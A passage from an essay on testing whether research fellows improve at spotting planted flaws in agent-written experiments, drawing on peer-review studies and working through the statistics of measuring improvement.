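None of these measures shows by itself whether a fellow's judgment is improving. A program could test that by giving fellows short agent-written experiments, some with known flaws, and counting how many flaws they find. For example, a test could have 10 experiments with a flaw that changes the conclusion and 5 that are sound. In one flawed experiment, a file name might reveal the answer to a reviewer who is supposed to be blind to it. In another, a script might count "Yes, but they are wrong" as agreement. Fellows see the report, code and data, and have 20 minutes per experiment to say whether to rely on the result and why. A flaw counts as found only if the fellow gives the right reason. The sound experiments help identify fellows who reject everything.

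Medical journals have tested peer reviewers in a similar way. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that one journal sent 607 reviewers three papers in which researchers had planted nine major errors, and the reviewers found an average of only 2.6. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on one of the papers, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. A fellow who finds 3 flaws of 10 may therefore be doing no worse than many experienced people. Mentors should take the test too, so that the program knows what a good score is.

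Ordinary training may not easily raise the score. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomized trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, including feedback and mentoring, did not improve their reports, though the estimate was imprecise. A checklist looks more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, newcomers with a short course and an online checklist correctly judged 6.39 of 9 items per paper, compared with 5.03 in the usual review process. But the items concerned missing information and changed outcomes, which are easier to put on a checklist than a flaw like a poor measure of flattery.

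The flawed experiments may be more useful for testing than for teaching. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) combined 42 papers and found that studying other people's errors improved learning by only 0.136 standard deviations on average. The gain was larger when learners explained the errors or received an explanation, so the missed flaws are worth going through after the test. The second test then needs new flaws of about the same difficulty. Half the fellows should take one version first and half the other, in case one is easier.

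Suppose a fellow finds 3 of 10 flaws in week 1 and 5 of 10 in week 12. This is weak evidence that the fellow improved. Someone who finds 40 percent of flaws on average, and whose ability doesn't change, would find at least two more flaws on the second test about one time in four. The 95 percent interval for this fellow's change runs from a fall of about 22 percentage points to a rise of about 62.

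If 20 fellows together went from finding 60 of 200 flaws to finding 100, the interval would narrow to a rise of roughly 11 to 29 points. The group would almost certainly have improved, but perhaps only because they had spent 12 weeks doing research. To find out whether hands-on practice helped, a program would have to assign it to a random half of the fellows and compare the two halves' improvements. With 10 fellows in each half, the margin of error on that difference would be about 19 points. With 120 fellows in total, the size of MATS's summer 2026 cohort, it would be about 8 points.
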